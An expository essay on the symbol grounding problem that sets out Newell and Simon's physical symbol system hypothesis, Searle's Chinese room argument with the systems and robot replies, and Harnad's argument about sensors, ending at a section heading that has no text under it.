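# The symbol grounding problem: how Newell, Searle and Harnad posed it, and why grounding a whole system of symbols is harder than grounding single words

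## What symbols are and what it would take for them to mean something

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols inside a thinking system could mean something to that system, and not only to the people who read them. For example, a weather program takes in pressure readings, solves its equations and prints "rain", and someone who reads the forecast fetches an umbrella. The program has no experience of rain. If its programmers had it print "pluie" or "code 7" instead, its calculations would be the same, and a reader who knew what the output meant would still fetch an umbrella.

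In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how the interpretation of such symbols could be intrinsic to the system itself, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Applied to a computer simulation of the weather, his question is whether the word "rain" in the printout is about anything for the machine that printed it. This differs from an older complaint about thinking machines, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, that such a simulation does not produce real rain.

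### Rules that look only at shape

A symbol here is a physical token of arbitrary shape that can stand for something and that rules can combine with other tokens. It can be an ink mark, a sound or a voltage in a chip. The word "dog" is a symbol. A speaker can use it to make a listener think of a dog the listener never saw, as the computer scientist Casey Kennington (2026) points out in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Its shape is arbitrary because the three letters don't resemble a dog. Arbitrary means that another community could have settled on a different word, as many have. It does not mean random, as Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues (2018) note in *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems*.

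Symbols come in systems. Harnad (2003) calls the notion of a symbol in isolation useless in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, an encyclopedia entry with the same title as his 1990 paper. A symbol system is a set of symbols, with rules for combining and changing them by shape alone, that someone can interpret as a whole. The 1990 paper spells out this definition in eight conditions. Arithmetic is the standard example. The numeral "2" looks nothing like a pair of anything, but a reader can interpret "1 + 1 = 2", and every other string the rules allow, as a true statement about numbers.

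Syntax concerns the shape and order of symbols, and semantics concerns what they stand for. In linguistics, syntax means the grammar of sentences, but in computing it covers any rule that a machine can apply using only the marks themselves. Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation shows how little such rules require. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a Turing machine has a long tape divided into cells and a scanner that sits on one cell at a time. A table determines each step from the symbol in the current cell and the scanner's present state, without using what the symbol stands for. The machine then writes a symbol, erases one or moves to a neighbouring cell, and enters its next state.

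A toy machine illustrates this consequence. It has five tokens, K, L, M, # and %, and one rule: from any two strings of the form x # y and y # z, write x % z, where x, y and z can each be K, L or M. Someone types in K # L and L # M. The machine compares the tokens, finds that the first string ends with the same token that starts the second, and writes K % M. Then it stops, because no other pair of strings fits the rule.

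An outsider can read this as reasoning about a family or, equally well, about rank in a company.

| Token | Family reading | Company reading |
|---|---|---|
| K | Ada | the director |
| L | Ben | the sales manager |
| M | Cleo | the clerk |
| # | is a parent of | supervises |
| % | is a grandparent of | supervises the supervisor of |

The machine's output means that Ada is Cleo's grandparent on the family reading, and that the director supervises the clerk's supervisor on the company reading. Both conclusions are correct if the inputs were, and both come from the same comparison of the same marks. A complete log of the machine's operations would be identical in either case, so it would not help anyone decide which conclusion the machine was "really" reaching.

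Some readings fail. Suppose # and % both mean "is a friend of". The machine will soon print falsehoods, since the friends of one's friends are often strangers. A reading has to fit the whole pattern, which is what Harnad means by calling a symbol system "systematically interpretable". He values this property, the reason people build such systems. But two readings of the toy machine already pass this test, and anyone can invent a third (K, L and M are stations on a railway line, # means "is one stop before" and % means "is two stops before"). On Harnad's view, the numerals in a running desk calculator mean no more to the calculator than numerals on paper mean to the paper.

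### Meaning of one's own and meaning on loan

A symbol's referent is the thing, event or state of affairs it stands for. On the family reading, the referent of K is Ada. There is more to a symbol's meaning than its referent, as the logician Gottlob Frege argued in the nineteenth century. When Harnad wrote the 2003 entry, "Tony Blair" and "the UK's current prime minister" had the same referent but different meanings. A symbol can also have a meaning but no referent, and the philosopher Jeff Speaks (2007) gives "Zeus" as an example in *Intentionality*.

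Harnad holds that a word's meaning includes at least the means its user has of picking out its referent. A description such as "the UK's current prime minister" states those means explicitly, since it refers to whoever now holds that office in that country. But the description is itself made of words, and each of them needs its own means of picking something out. A bare name such as "Tony" has no parts to look up, so its user must pick out the man in some other way. Harnad guesses that brains have the know-how for this without being able to state it.

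The token K has meaning only because its reader knows how to interpret it. Philosophers call this kind of meaning derived, because it comes from an outside interpreter. Intrinsic meaning, by contrast, is the meaning a symbol has for the system that uses it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) gives the usual test for it, whether a system's representations are meaningful independently of how external agents, such as humans, interpret them. Maps and fuel gauges seem to have only derived meaning. As Speaks explains, a fuel gauge's needle is about the petrol in the tank, and the natural explanation for this involves the thoughts of the people who make and read gauges.

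Making a text interactive does not obviously give it meaning of its own. In *Intentionality*, Daniel Dennett and John Haugeland (1987) start with a printed encyclopedia, which contains information only as a tool for its readers. If we load its text into a computer and turn the index into a program that answers questions, a naive user might suppose that someone was answering. Believers in intrinsic meaning reply that the computerized encyclopedia is still just a faster reference book.

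Dennett and Haugeland also describe a drinks machine built in the United States. A quarter puts the machine into an internal state that its makers read as "quarter received". If a metal slug produces the same state, they count it as a mistake. Suppose someone then ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as quarters, and ordinary vending machines cannot tell the two coins apart. The machine works exactly as before, but a quarter-balboa now counts as a correct detection and an American quarter counts as a slug. This case is harder than the toy machine with its five tokens because real coins trigger the detector, which puts it in contact with the world. Even with that contact, the owners' purposes have to settle which coins the state is about.

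Most philosophers would agree so far, but they disagree about people. John Searle, Jerry Fodor and Saul Kripke, among others, hold that when a man looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse, there is a fact about what he is thinking, however anyone interprets him. Dennett denies that people are special, and counts Haugeland, W. V. O. Quine and "almost everyone else in AI" as allies. Everyone accepts that a written shopping list has derived meaning. Dennett argues that if the shopper memorises the items instead, whatever stores them in the brain has exactly the same status as the ink. In Panama the machine's state comes to mean "quarter-balboa" once someone selects the machine for detecting those coins, and Dennett and Haugeland's article applies the same rule of interpretation to human minds.

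If Dennett is right, demanding intrinsic meaning of machines means demanding something that people lack too. That would be a serious objection to how Harnad words the problem. It would do less damage to the problem itself, because a shopper can find the milk, while the token K is connected to Ada only when somebody consults a table. Harnad's requirement for grounding rests on this difference, since it says that the connection between a symbol and its referent must not depend solely on connections made by the brains of outside interpreters. Both camps can ask whether a given machine meets this requirement. Harnad leaves open whether meeting it would be enough for meaning. A robot might pick out everything its words refer to and still, for all anyone could tell, have no conscious experience of meaning anything by them.

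### Icon, index and symbol

The grounding literature takes its terms for the ways a sign can connect with its object from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. His *What Is a Sign?* (1894) distinguishes icons, indices and symbols. An icon works by likeness, as a portrait does. An index works by physical connection. A weathercock shows the direction of the wind because the wind turns it. A symbol works by usage. The word "bird" applies to birds because speakers have come to associate it with them, though it doesn't look like a bird and can be used when none is nearby.

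Real signs are often mixtures. A photograph resembles its subject, but light from the subject also forced the image to match it point by point, so Peirce also classed it as an index. By 1903, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, he doubted that anyone could find a pure icon or a pure index. For machines, the useful part of the idea of an index is regular co-occurrence. If a camera system outputs the label "horse" whenever a horse is in view, the label is an index of horses, just as a weathercock is an index of the wind's direction, even though the label's spelling is arbitrary.

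Peirce also saw that words need indices. He imagined two men on a country road, one of whom says that the owner of "that house" is the richest man in these parts. The other has to ask which house, and learns something only once he has spotted it. If he then walks to a distant village and says that the owner of a house is the richest man in those parts, he refers to nothing unless he can explain how to get from the village to the house. Peirce classed even the letters in a lawyer's example (A and B are married, C is their child, D is the brother of A, so D is the uncle of C) as indices, because their function is to point. The tokens K, L and M could serve that function only after someone had pointed out Ada, Ben and Cleo.

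Peirce's use of "symbol" differs somewhat from the one in computing. For Peirce, a symbol is linked to its object only through a mind that uses the symbol, whereas in computing a token that rules can manipulate is a symbol whether or not it has a user. Taniguchi and colleagues object that Harnad's problem treats the words people exchange and the tokens inside a mind as the same kind of thing, when the brain probably contains no such discrete tokens. They may well be right about the brain, but a child or a robot would still have to connect the public word "cup" with cups.

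### Learning from examples

A machine needs some way of telling horses from mules to label only the horses "horse", and this is hard to write down as a rule. When Kennington asks university students what "red" means, they say it is a colour, or mention wavelengths or the cells of the eye. Small children know none of this but can easily pick out red things, because they have seen red things while hearing the word.

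A neural network learns in a roughly similar way. It has many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, some of which excite it and some of which inhibit it, and passes on a signal of its own. To teach the network to name animals, a trainer feeds in a picture, compares the name that comes out with the right one, and lets a learning algorithm adjust all the connection strengths slightly to reduce the error. After enough pictures, the network can name horses that were not among them. Nobody writes its rule for horses and no single connection contains that rule, whereas a person wrote the toy machine's rule in advance and anyone can read it. The philosopher Matteo Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, presents the two approaches as long-standing rivals in the study of the mind, one using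 rule-governed operations on discrete symbols and the other using networks that adapt gradually with experience.

Learning helps connect a machine's word "rain" to actual rain only if the training examples include rain or something that carries traces of it. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. If it has had no other training, its examples contain the word "rain" only alongside other words, such as "heavy", "umbrella" and "Manchester". A vision-language model is trained on images together with text, so its examples at least include pictures of wet streets. Kennington advises against assuming that either kind of model captures meanings the way people do merely because it uses words well.

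Suppose engineers fit the weather program with a camera and a network that has learned to put out "rain" when drops fall and "snow" when flakes do. The two words are now connected to the weather without a reader supplying the connection, although a garden hose might also trigger "rain". The program still could not do anything with "no rain yet" or "the snow turned to rain". The words "no" and "yet" do not label anything that falls from the sky, and Harnad called a stock of names without such combinations "an inert taxonomy". Two questions remain. The first is what ties one symbol to one kind of thing, so that "rain" picks out rain and not water from a hose. The second is what grounds a whole set of related symbols together, so that a system that can use "the snow turned to rain" can also use "the rain turned to snow" and mean something different by it.

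## Newell's account: a symbol gives a system access to what it stands for

Allen Newell held that a symbol stands for a thing by giving a system access to it. On this view, a robot's symbol for a block stands for the block because the robot, given the symbol, can move the block or adjust its own behaviour to where the block is. Newell developed the idea with Herbert Simon, his colleague at Carnegie Mellon University. The classic statement is in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976).

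Newell and Simon presented the idea of access as a late discovery. Logicians such as Frege, Whitehead and Russell had made progress by treating logic as "a game played with meaningless tokens". The zeros and ones in Turing's machine also seemed to stand for nothing. The computers of the mid-1940s could store programs as data and run them, but in Newell and Simon's view they still lacked "the physical relation that underlies meaning". That relation arrived in 1956 with list processing, a way of programming in which one list can contain the memory addresses of other lists. Colleagues kept asking which list finally held the data, but no list did; there were only symbols that led to further structures of symbols.

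### The physical symbol system

In this account, symbols are physical patterns. Symbol tokens in some physical relation, such as side by side, form an expression. The system also contains processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Newell and Simon called such systems "physical" because engineers can build them under the laws of physics, and because they need not be human. The toy machine with the tokens K, L and M fits the description so far, because K # L is an expression and the machine's one rule is a process that creates new expressions.

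Newell and Simon add that the system exists in a world that includes objects other than its own expressions, and they define two relations, designation and interpretation. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, "can either affect the object itself or behave in ways depending on the object". A system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system, given the expression, can carry out that process. For example, a computer interprets a stored instruction to sort a list when it reaches the instruction and sorts the list. This sense of "interpret" does not cover an outsider reading K as Ada.

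The system must meet some further requirements to be fully general. Any symbol may designate any expression, so the choice of token is arbitrary. The system must have an expression for every process it can perform, and processes that can create or change any expression. Expressions must last until something alters them, and the system must be able to hold an essentially unlimited number. What a complex expression designates is less arbitrary, because its tokens and the relations among them determine it. "A is on B" and "B is on A" can therefore designate different states of affairs although they contain the same tokens. Newell and Simon had space only to mention these requirements, and did not describe how relations among tokens come to match relations among things.

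Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that someone could organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence. They used "general intelligent action" to mean behaviour with the same scope as human action, which suits the system's ends and adapts to its environment within some limits of speed and complexity.

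Newell and Simon compared their physical symbol system hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, a short, general claim that helped researchers know what kind of cause to look for, and they accepted that it could be false. As evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, they cited the many programs that already played games, solved puzzles and, increasingly, handled language and visual scenes. As evidence that symbol systems are necessary, they cited programs that modelled how people solve problems, and they counted the lack of any equally specific rival theory as further support. But Augusto (2021) notes in *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* that their own research concentrated on tasks such as theorem proving, which need no motor abilities. Such tasks hardly test the part of the definition that concerns objects outside the machine.

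### An address and a block

In *Physical symbol systems* (1980), Newell restated designation so that it always involves a process P as well as two entities, X and Y. In the wording Augusto quotes, X designates Y if, "when P takes X as input, its behavior depends on Y".

Suppose a list of stations (Leeds, York, Hull) starts at cell 40 of a computer's memory, and cell 12 contains the number 40. A printing process reads the number in cell 12, goes to cell 40 and prints the station stored there, "Leeds". If someone replaces Leeds with Selby, the same process with the same input prints "Selby". Its behaviour depends on the list, so the token 40 designates the list for that process. A process that only adds 1 to the number in cell 12 produces 41 whatever the stations are, so the token does not designate the list for that process. Similarly, K does not designate Ada in the toy machine, because the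 machine would print K % M even if Ada had never existed.

For example, a robot with a camera and an arm stands next to a table with a block on it. The camera's software writes the expression "BLOCK AT 3, 5" into memory. Later, the arm's software reads the expression, moves the gripper to that position and closes it. If the block had been at 6, 2, the camera's software would have written those numbers and the arm would have gone there instead. The arm's movement depends on the block, and the robot can lift the block, so the expression designates the block under both the 1976 and the 1980 definitions.

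Newell explained this kind of case by saying that if a system can create an expression that depends in some way on an entity, a process can later take up that expression and behave in a way that depends on the entity. He stated that the entity may be in the external world or in memory. The two cases still differ, because the printing process consults the list at the moment of printing, while the arm relies on where the block was at noon. If someone moves the block half a minute later, the gripper will miss it.

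Some programs only appear to deal with physical blocks. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a program from the early 1970s, could carry out the typed command "Pick up a big red block" and reply "OK", as LibreTexts' *Symbols and Situations* describes. Its blocks existed only in a simulation, so its expressions for them gave it access only to other data in the same computer.

### Structures stored elsewhere

Newell later gave a narrower account of symbols with Paul Rosenbloom and John Laird, his partners in building Soar, a program meant to model the fixed machinery of human thought. *Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989) describes a symbol token as a pattern in one memory structure that gives access to a "distal" structure, one stored elsewhere in memory. In an ordinary computer, the token is a string of bits that the machine can send to its memory-address register,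 which selects the cell to read.

They argue that a thinking system needs such tokens because it can't assemble everything a computation will use in one place beforehand. To know exactly which facts a problem will require, the system would already have to have solved it, so it has to fetch material as it goes. That requires a token where the work is happening, a path from the token to the distant structure (perhaps with a search along the way), and a path for returning the contents.

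This explains how a system finds what it has already stored. Newell and colleagues did not offer it as an explanation of how symbols represent the world. They list memory, symbols, operations and interpretation as the functions that make a symbol system, and add that none of these, "not even symbols", has the function of representing the external world. They assign that function to the computational system as a whole, and refer readers to a chapter by Zenon Pylyshyn in the same book for an explanation of how it is possible.

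In a note, they suggest that one could conceivably treat the external world as another level of memory, beyond the magnetic tapes. Tokens would then specify addresses in the world, and the system would fetch what is there by perceiving and moving. On this suggestion, the robot's "3, 5" is the address of a spot on the table. The comparison works well for places but less well for kinds of things. Engineers number memory cells and wire each number to its cell, but cats have no such numbers, so a robot sent to fetch one has to recognise it by its looks and may mistake a fox for a cat.

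### What Newell explained and what he assumed

Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Newell had posed it earlier, in the sense that he made standing for something part of the definition of a symbol system and described it as a causal relation. Anyone can test for this relation, without reading the symbols, by changing the object and watching whether the system's behaviour changes. This was an advance on the logicians' game, in which any meaning the tokens had came from outside.

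If a system can create an expression that depends on the block, the rest of Newell's account follows. But he did not explain how a system acquires a process that writes "BLOCK" for blocks and not for shoeboxes. A programmer might write the process, or training might produce it, and his definition would apply equally in either case. In the abstract of *Physical symbol systems*, he proposed only as a hypothesis that symbols in his sense include the ones people use every day.

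In *The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* (2007), the computer scientist Nils Nilsson defended Newell and Simon against the objection that a physical symbol system only shuffles meaningless tokens. He replied that critics overlook designation, since the hypothesis assumes that perception and action will connect a system's symbols to objects whenever the task requires it. He is right that the definition mentions objects from the start. But the grounding problem is how that connection comes about, and assuming the connection doesn't explain it.

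Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, described the connection in more detail. They were answering researchers who held that people handle everyday situations by responding to them directly, with few or no internal symbols. One of them, Lucy Suchman, described a canoeist who plans a course through rapids but, once in the current, abandons the plan and relies on skill. Vera and Simon replied that a good plan includes ways of recovering from deviations, and that anyone likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to attempt the rapids.

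Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, was by then among the critics. With Fernando Flores he had pointed out that drivers don't ask themselves how far to turn the wheel on a bend. Vera and Simon accept this, but they think the driver uses symbols unconsciously while being aware only of following the road. In their account, light from the road reaches the driver's retinas, and the perceptual system encodes it as a symbol for a curve to the left. That symbol triggers a stored rule: "If the road curves to the left—turn to the left". The second half of the rule is another symbol, which the motor system converts into muscle contractions.

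They also describe how a symbol comes to stand for something. Certain patterns of stimulation cause a system to create the symbol CAT, which designates the animal. A separate symbol designates the word "cat", and each symbol can call up the other. Perceptual and motor processes give the system "its semantics, the operational definitions of its symbols". Whether CAT correctly indicates that a cat is present depends on how accurately the system encodes the stimulation.

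This is a good answer to the charge that symbol systems must be cut off from their surroundings. It is a much less complete account of grounding, because grounding depends almost entirely on the encoding process, which Vera and Simon mostly take as given. They concede that AI researchers had simulated the perception of a curving road only with great difficulty. They also grant that expressions such as "China" and "empirically true" have complex and very indirect connections to what they denote, and they refer readers to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke for a fuller theory.

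Their reply also makes the hypothesis harder to test. They count Rodney Brooks's robots as good examples of symbolic systems, even though Brooks set out to do without internal representations. If even these robots use symbols, it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that intelligence doesn't need symbols.

### Whether access to an address is reference

The editor of a volume that reprints the 1976 lecture writes that the lecture's definitions of designation and interpretation "concern only relationships and processes that occur within a computer", whereas philosophers and linguists usually explain such terms by a system's relation to its environment. *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* is harsher and dismisses as naive the claims by Newell and his collaborators that they had already captured representation.

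The objection succeeds for addresses. Suppose a programmer makes K the address of a record that reads "Ada, born 1950, lives in Leeds". The machine can now fetch the record, and its output will depend on what the record contains. But if Ada moves to York, nothing in the machine changes until somebody updates the file, because K gives access only to a description of Ada, which consists of more symbols. Any account of reference must also allow for misidentification, as when a fox triggers the symbol CAT. An address cannot misidentify anything, since the number 40 leads to whatever is in cell 40.

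The editor's note is too sweeping as a reading of Newell, who explicitly included entities in the external world among the things a symbol can stand for. The robot's expression meets his definition because it gives the robot access to a real block on a table.

Newell's definition is also too broad. If the robot had no camera and a technician looked at the table and typed "BLOCK AT 3, 5", the arm would still find the block and lift it, so the expression would still designate the block. But the technician would have matched the expression to the block by sight, and the robot could not find a block without that help. Harnad's requirement for grounding was meant to exclude this dependence on a person, but Newell's definition allows it.

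Dependence alone also doesn't pick out the right object. With the camera back in place, the arm's movement depends on the block but also on the lamp above the table, since in the dark the camera's software would write nothing. Newell could reply that the robot's action shows which of the two its expression is about, because the arm lifts the block and leaves the lamp alone. But this reply doesn't work for Dennett and Haugeland's drinks machine, which treats a quarter and a slug alike, because Newell's definition contains no standard for calling the machine's response to the slug a mistake.

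The hypothesis is also unclear about where the system ends. A computer with no sensors can meet every requirement on the 1976 list, because its expressions can designate one another and its own processes. If such a computer is supposed to have sufficient means for intelligence, the hypothesis faces Searle's argument that running a program gives symbols no meaning. The hypothesis is easier to defend if cameras and arms count as parts of the system, but then its truth depends heavily on how those parts sort the world into blocks, cats and curving roads. Newell and Simon left that sorting for others to work out.

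## Searle's argument that running a program gives symbols no meaning

John Searle argued that a computer could perfectly follow a program for manipulating symbols and still not understand any of them. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against a view he named "strong AI", which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that its program also explains how people understand them. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for testing theories about the mind.

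Searle twice cited Newell as holding the strong view. He reported that Newell and Simon had claimed in a 1963 paper that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as people, and he liked how straightforward the claim was. He also cited Newell's 1979 lecture "Physical symbol systems" for the idea that the essence of the mental is the operation of a physical symbol system.

Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader will answer that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script", a stock of general information about what happens in restaurants.

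### The man in the room

Searle imagines being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and could not confidently tell the writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. Then he receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him what Chinese symbols to hand back in response to certain shapes in it. Without his knowledge, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. He also doesn't know that they call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program".

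The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any native speaker would. After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. But he answers the English questions because he knows that the story is about a burned hamburger, whereas he answers the Chinese ones by comparing shapes and copying out other shapes. The toy machine did the same with K # L and L # M, using a much shorter list of rules.

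Unlike the toy machine, Searle can tell us whether he understands. As Harnad (1991) explains in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, nobody can normally check whether another body has a mind, because the only way to find out would be to be that body. But strong AI implies that the same program produces the same mental states in whatever runs it. Searle can therefore take the computer's place, run the program himself and report that he understands no Chinese.

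The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* presents the reasoning as two premises and a conclusion. With its second premise split in two, the argument runs as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. The man in the room could run that program.
3. He would still not understand Chinese.
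4. Therefore strong AI is false.

People who give the systems reply reject premise 2, because they think the man is only one part of the system that runs the program. Those who give what the encyclopedia calls the virtual mind reply reject premise 1. They think strong AI requires only that the running program create a mind that understands Chinese, and this mind need not be the man or the machine. A few critics reject premise 3 and hold that the man might understand Chinese. Supporters of the robot reply accept all three premises. They agree that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but they think a computer with a body could understand.

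Searle also concluded more broadly that no program could be enough for understanding, because rules about the shapes of symbols never supply their meanings. He argued that a person could follow any such rules without understanding anything. Many critics accept his claim about the man in the room but reject this broader conclusion.

### What the memorising man leaves open

According to the systems reply, the whole system understands the story. The man is only one part of it, corresponding to a computer's central processor, and the other parts are a ledger of rules, scratch paper and a stock of Chinese symbols. Searle answers by having the man memorise the ledger and the symbols and do all the calculations in his head, so that he can leave the room and work outdoors. Everything in the system is now inside the man, and he still doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger.

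Some defenders of the reply say that the memorising man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the two are not even remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He argues that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that by this standard his stomach might understand things too, since anyone can describe digestion as information processing.

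Defenders of the reply have since argued that Searle can't infer what the system inside the man knows from what the man knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosophers Ned Block and David Cole argue that memorising the rules would not turn the man into the system, and that the result would be more like two people in one head. Cole imagines questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers will reflect beliefs and memories that come from the program, not Searle's own height or breakfast. If anyone understands the questions, then, it is someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand them is no evidence that nobody does.

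The computer scientist John McCarthy, in his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), wrote that the memorising man would be doing what computers do all the time, which is to run an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of another program. Dyer, in *Intentionality and Computationalism*, gives an example with Lisp, a programming language in which the command CAR returns the first element of a list. Suppose that a program written in Lisp answers questions about Lisp in English. It replies correctly when someone asks it what CAR is, but typing the same question directly into the Lisp interpreter produces an error message. The interpreter can't answer the question even though it carries out every step of the program that can.

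Dyer also asks us to imagine reading in *Science* that a tiny, intelligent creature controls all the nerve cells in our heads by following a big book of instructions, with no idea what it is doing. We would be astonished, but we would not conclude that we had never understood English.

These replies succeed against Searle's claim that if the man doesn't understand, nothing in him can. The philosopher Jack Copeland, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that parts of our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few cricketers could solve one themselves. Harnad sides with Searle and dismisses the second personality as an increasingly implausible way to save a hypothesis. His complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't restore Searle's proof.

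The defenders lack a positive reason to think that the second personality means anything by its words. Suppose it says in Chinese that it had dumplings for breakfast. Nobody ate any dumplings, and neither the man nor the rules he memorised have ever had anything to do with dumplings. The Chinese word for "dumpling" is connected to other Chinese words, but it is connected to dumplings only through the people who wrote the rules and those who read the answers.

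### A camera and a pair of arms

The robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, supplies the missing connection by putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink. The Chinese symbol for a hamburger would appear when the camera faced a hamburger, and would help steer the robot's hand towards it. In Newell's terms, the symbol would designate hamburgers.

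Searle first responded that anyone who gives the robot reply "tacitly concedes that cognition is not solely a matter of formal symbol manipulation", because the reply adds causal relations with the outside world. He is right, and this is a large concession, because strong AI implied that the right program would produce understanding on any machine. If the robot reply is correct, two computers could run the same program and only the one with a body would understand it. Tim Crane, who came to accept a version of the robot reply, also accepts this consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that meaning might "begin to get a foothold" once the outside world affects the room, but that thinking would then be more than symbol manipulation.

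Searle did not think the robot would understand anything either. He imagines himself inside it in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. The encyclopedia describes a variant in which the camera's signals arrive as digits on a ticker tape in the room. If the camera is facing a hamburger, the tape prints a long row of ones and zeros. The man looks them up in his enlarged rule book and passes out a string of characters, and the robot's arm picks up the hamburger. The man has seen only digits and characters, and to him the digits are just more symbols to look up. Searle concludes that the robot has no thoughts about anything and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

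The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that this shows only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between the robot and the world, not that every causal link would fail. Fodor didn't yet have an account of the right kind, and he wrote extensively about it over the next two decades.

The distinction between the man and the system also matters more for the robot than for the original room. The encyclopedia suggests that if someone asked the robot in Chinese what it sees, the robot might answer "I see you!", while Searle, asked in English by telephone, would complain about seeing the same four walls. If the robot smashed much of Tokyo, Searle would not be guilty of the damage. The robot has contact with hamburgers and only the man inside is cut off from them, whereas in the original room neither the man nor the system had any contact with them.

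Searle's disagreement with Fodor and others also concerned the nature of meaning. Around 1980 many philosophers were coming to think that what a word refers to depends on its causal connections with the world. Hilary Putnam argued that a brain kept in a vat since birth, with a computer feeding it signals, could not think about vats, because it had never had any contact with one. According to the encyclopedia, Searle resisted this view and continued to treat meaning as subjective and tied to consciousness. On that view, the question is what the robot experiences, and adding more cameras would not settle it.

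### Harnad's argument about sensors

Searle answered the systems reply by having the man memorise the rest of the system. This answer doesn't work for a robot, because a person can memorise a rule book but not a camera. In *Minds, Machines and Searle*, Harnad (1989) used this difference to argue that the Chinese room works against purely symbolic models of the mind but not against models that are partly nonsymbolic. He had been giving the paper as a talk for about a year when he posted its ten main points to an internet discussion group and invited objections (Harnad 1986, *Searle, Turing, Symbols, Categories*).

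His argument starts with the camera, which is a transducer, a device that turns one form of energy into another. It turns light into an electrical signal. A program can simulate this process, but a simulated camera takes in no light, just as a simulated aeroplane doesn't fly. A robot that deals with real objects therefore has to do something besides manipulate symbols.

To show that such a robot does not see, Searle would have to do everything the robot does and then report that he sees nothing. Harnad argues that he can't. If Searle accepts the camera's output, as the man with the ticker tape does, the camera is doing part of the robot's work, so Searle is not the whole system and the systems reply is "perfectly correct". If he does the camera's job himself by looking at the hamburger, he sees it.

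Harnad thought that earlier robot replies had added a body arbitrarily, whereas his argument gave a reason for it. A machine passes Alan Turing's test if nobody can tell it from a person in typed conversation. Harnad proposed a harder version, the Total Turing Test, in which the machine must also do everything people do with real objects, indistinguishably from the way they do it. He doubted that a machine could pass even the typed test without these abilities, since it would have to talk about the world entirely from hearsay.

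Dyer's first objection was that a programmer could simulate the robot's surroundings as well as its brain, and send the program exactly the signals that a camera in a real room would have sent. The system would then need no transducers, and a man with a rule book could do everything it does. This is true, but the robot's symbol for a chair would then depend on data about a simulated chair, as the symbols in SHRDLU depended on simulated blocks. Dyer accepts this, and thinks that "chair" needs grounding only in internal representations that let the system behave as if it remembered seeing a chair. His proposal might explain how a machine could talk convincingly about chairs, but it doesn't explain why its words would refer to real chairs.

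Dyer's other objection is that every circuit element in a computer is also a transducer, so a computer is no more purely computational than a brain is. He is right about the circuits, but the program doesn't depend on their particular physics. An engineer could replace the transistors with water valves, or with a person using pencil and paper, and the same program would still run, though very slowly. The robot's camera can't be replaced this way, because the robot needs a part that responds to light in order to see.

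Four years after Harnad's paper, Searle replied in *The Failures of Computationalism* (1993). He allowed that the Chinese room might not refute Harnad's robot, but asked, "Maybe so, but who cares?" He thought Harnad had picked sensors because the man in the room could not take over their role. He called the addition "ad hoc and ill motivated" because nobody had studied how brains produce understanding and found that sensors were the crucial ingredient. He also insisted that the room as a whole, like the man, has no way of getting from syntax to semantics, and that neither does the robot.

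The comparison with the room is weak, because the robot has a camera and the man does not. The charge that the addition is ad hoc is more serious, because a very small addition can make a machine immune to Searle's argument. Suppose someone attaches a light sensor to Schank's story program and has it print "Good evening" after dark. Searle could not take over this machine's work either, because he would have to leave out the sensor or notice for himself that it was dark. Harnad's argument therefore exempts this machine from Searle's, even though the sensor does not connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers.

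Harnad's argument saves the robot reply from Searle's refutation, but it doesn't show that any robot understands anything, and Harnad didn't think it did. He warned against treating sensors as mere attachments to a symbol system that does the real thinking, giving the light sensors on a bank's doors as an example. He argued that if the processes at a robot's surface can't be symbolic, there is no reason to assume that everything between its camera and its motors is symbolic either. A supporter of the robot reply therefore has to explain what happens behind the camera, including how the sight of a hamburger comes to control one symbol and not another.

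### The causal powers of brains

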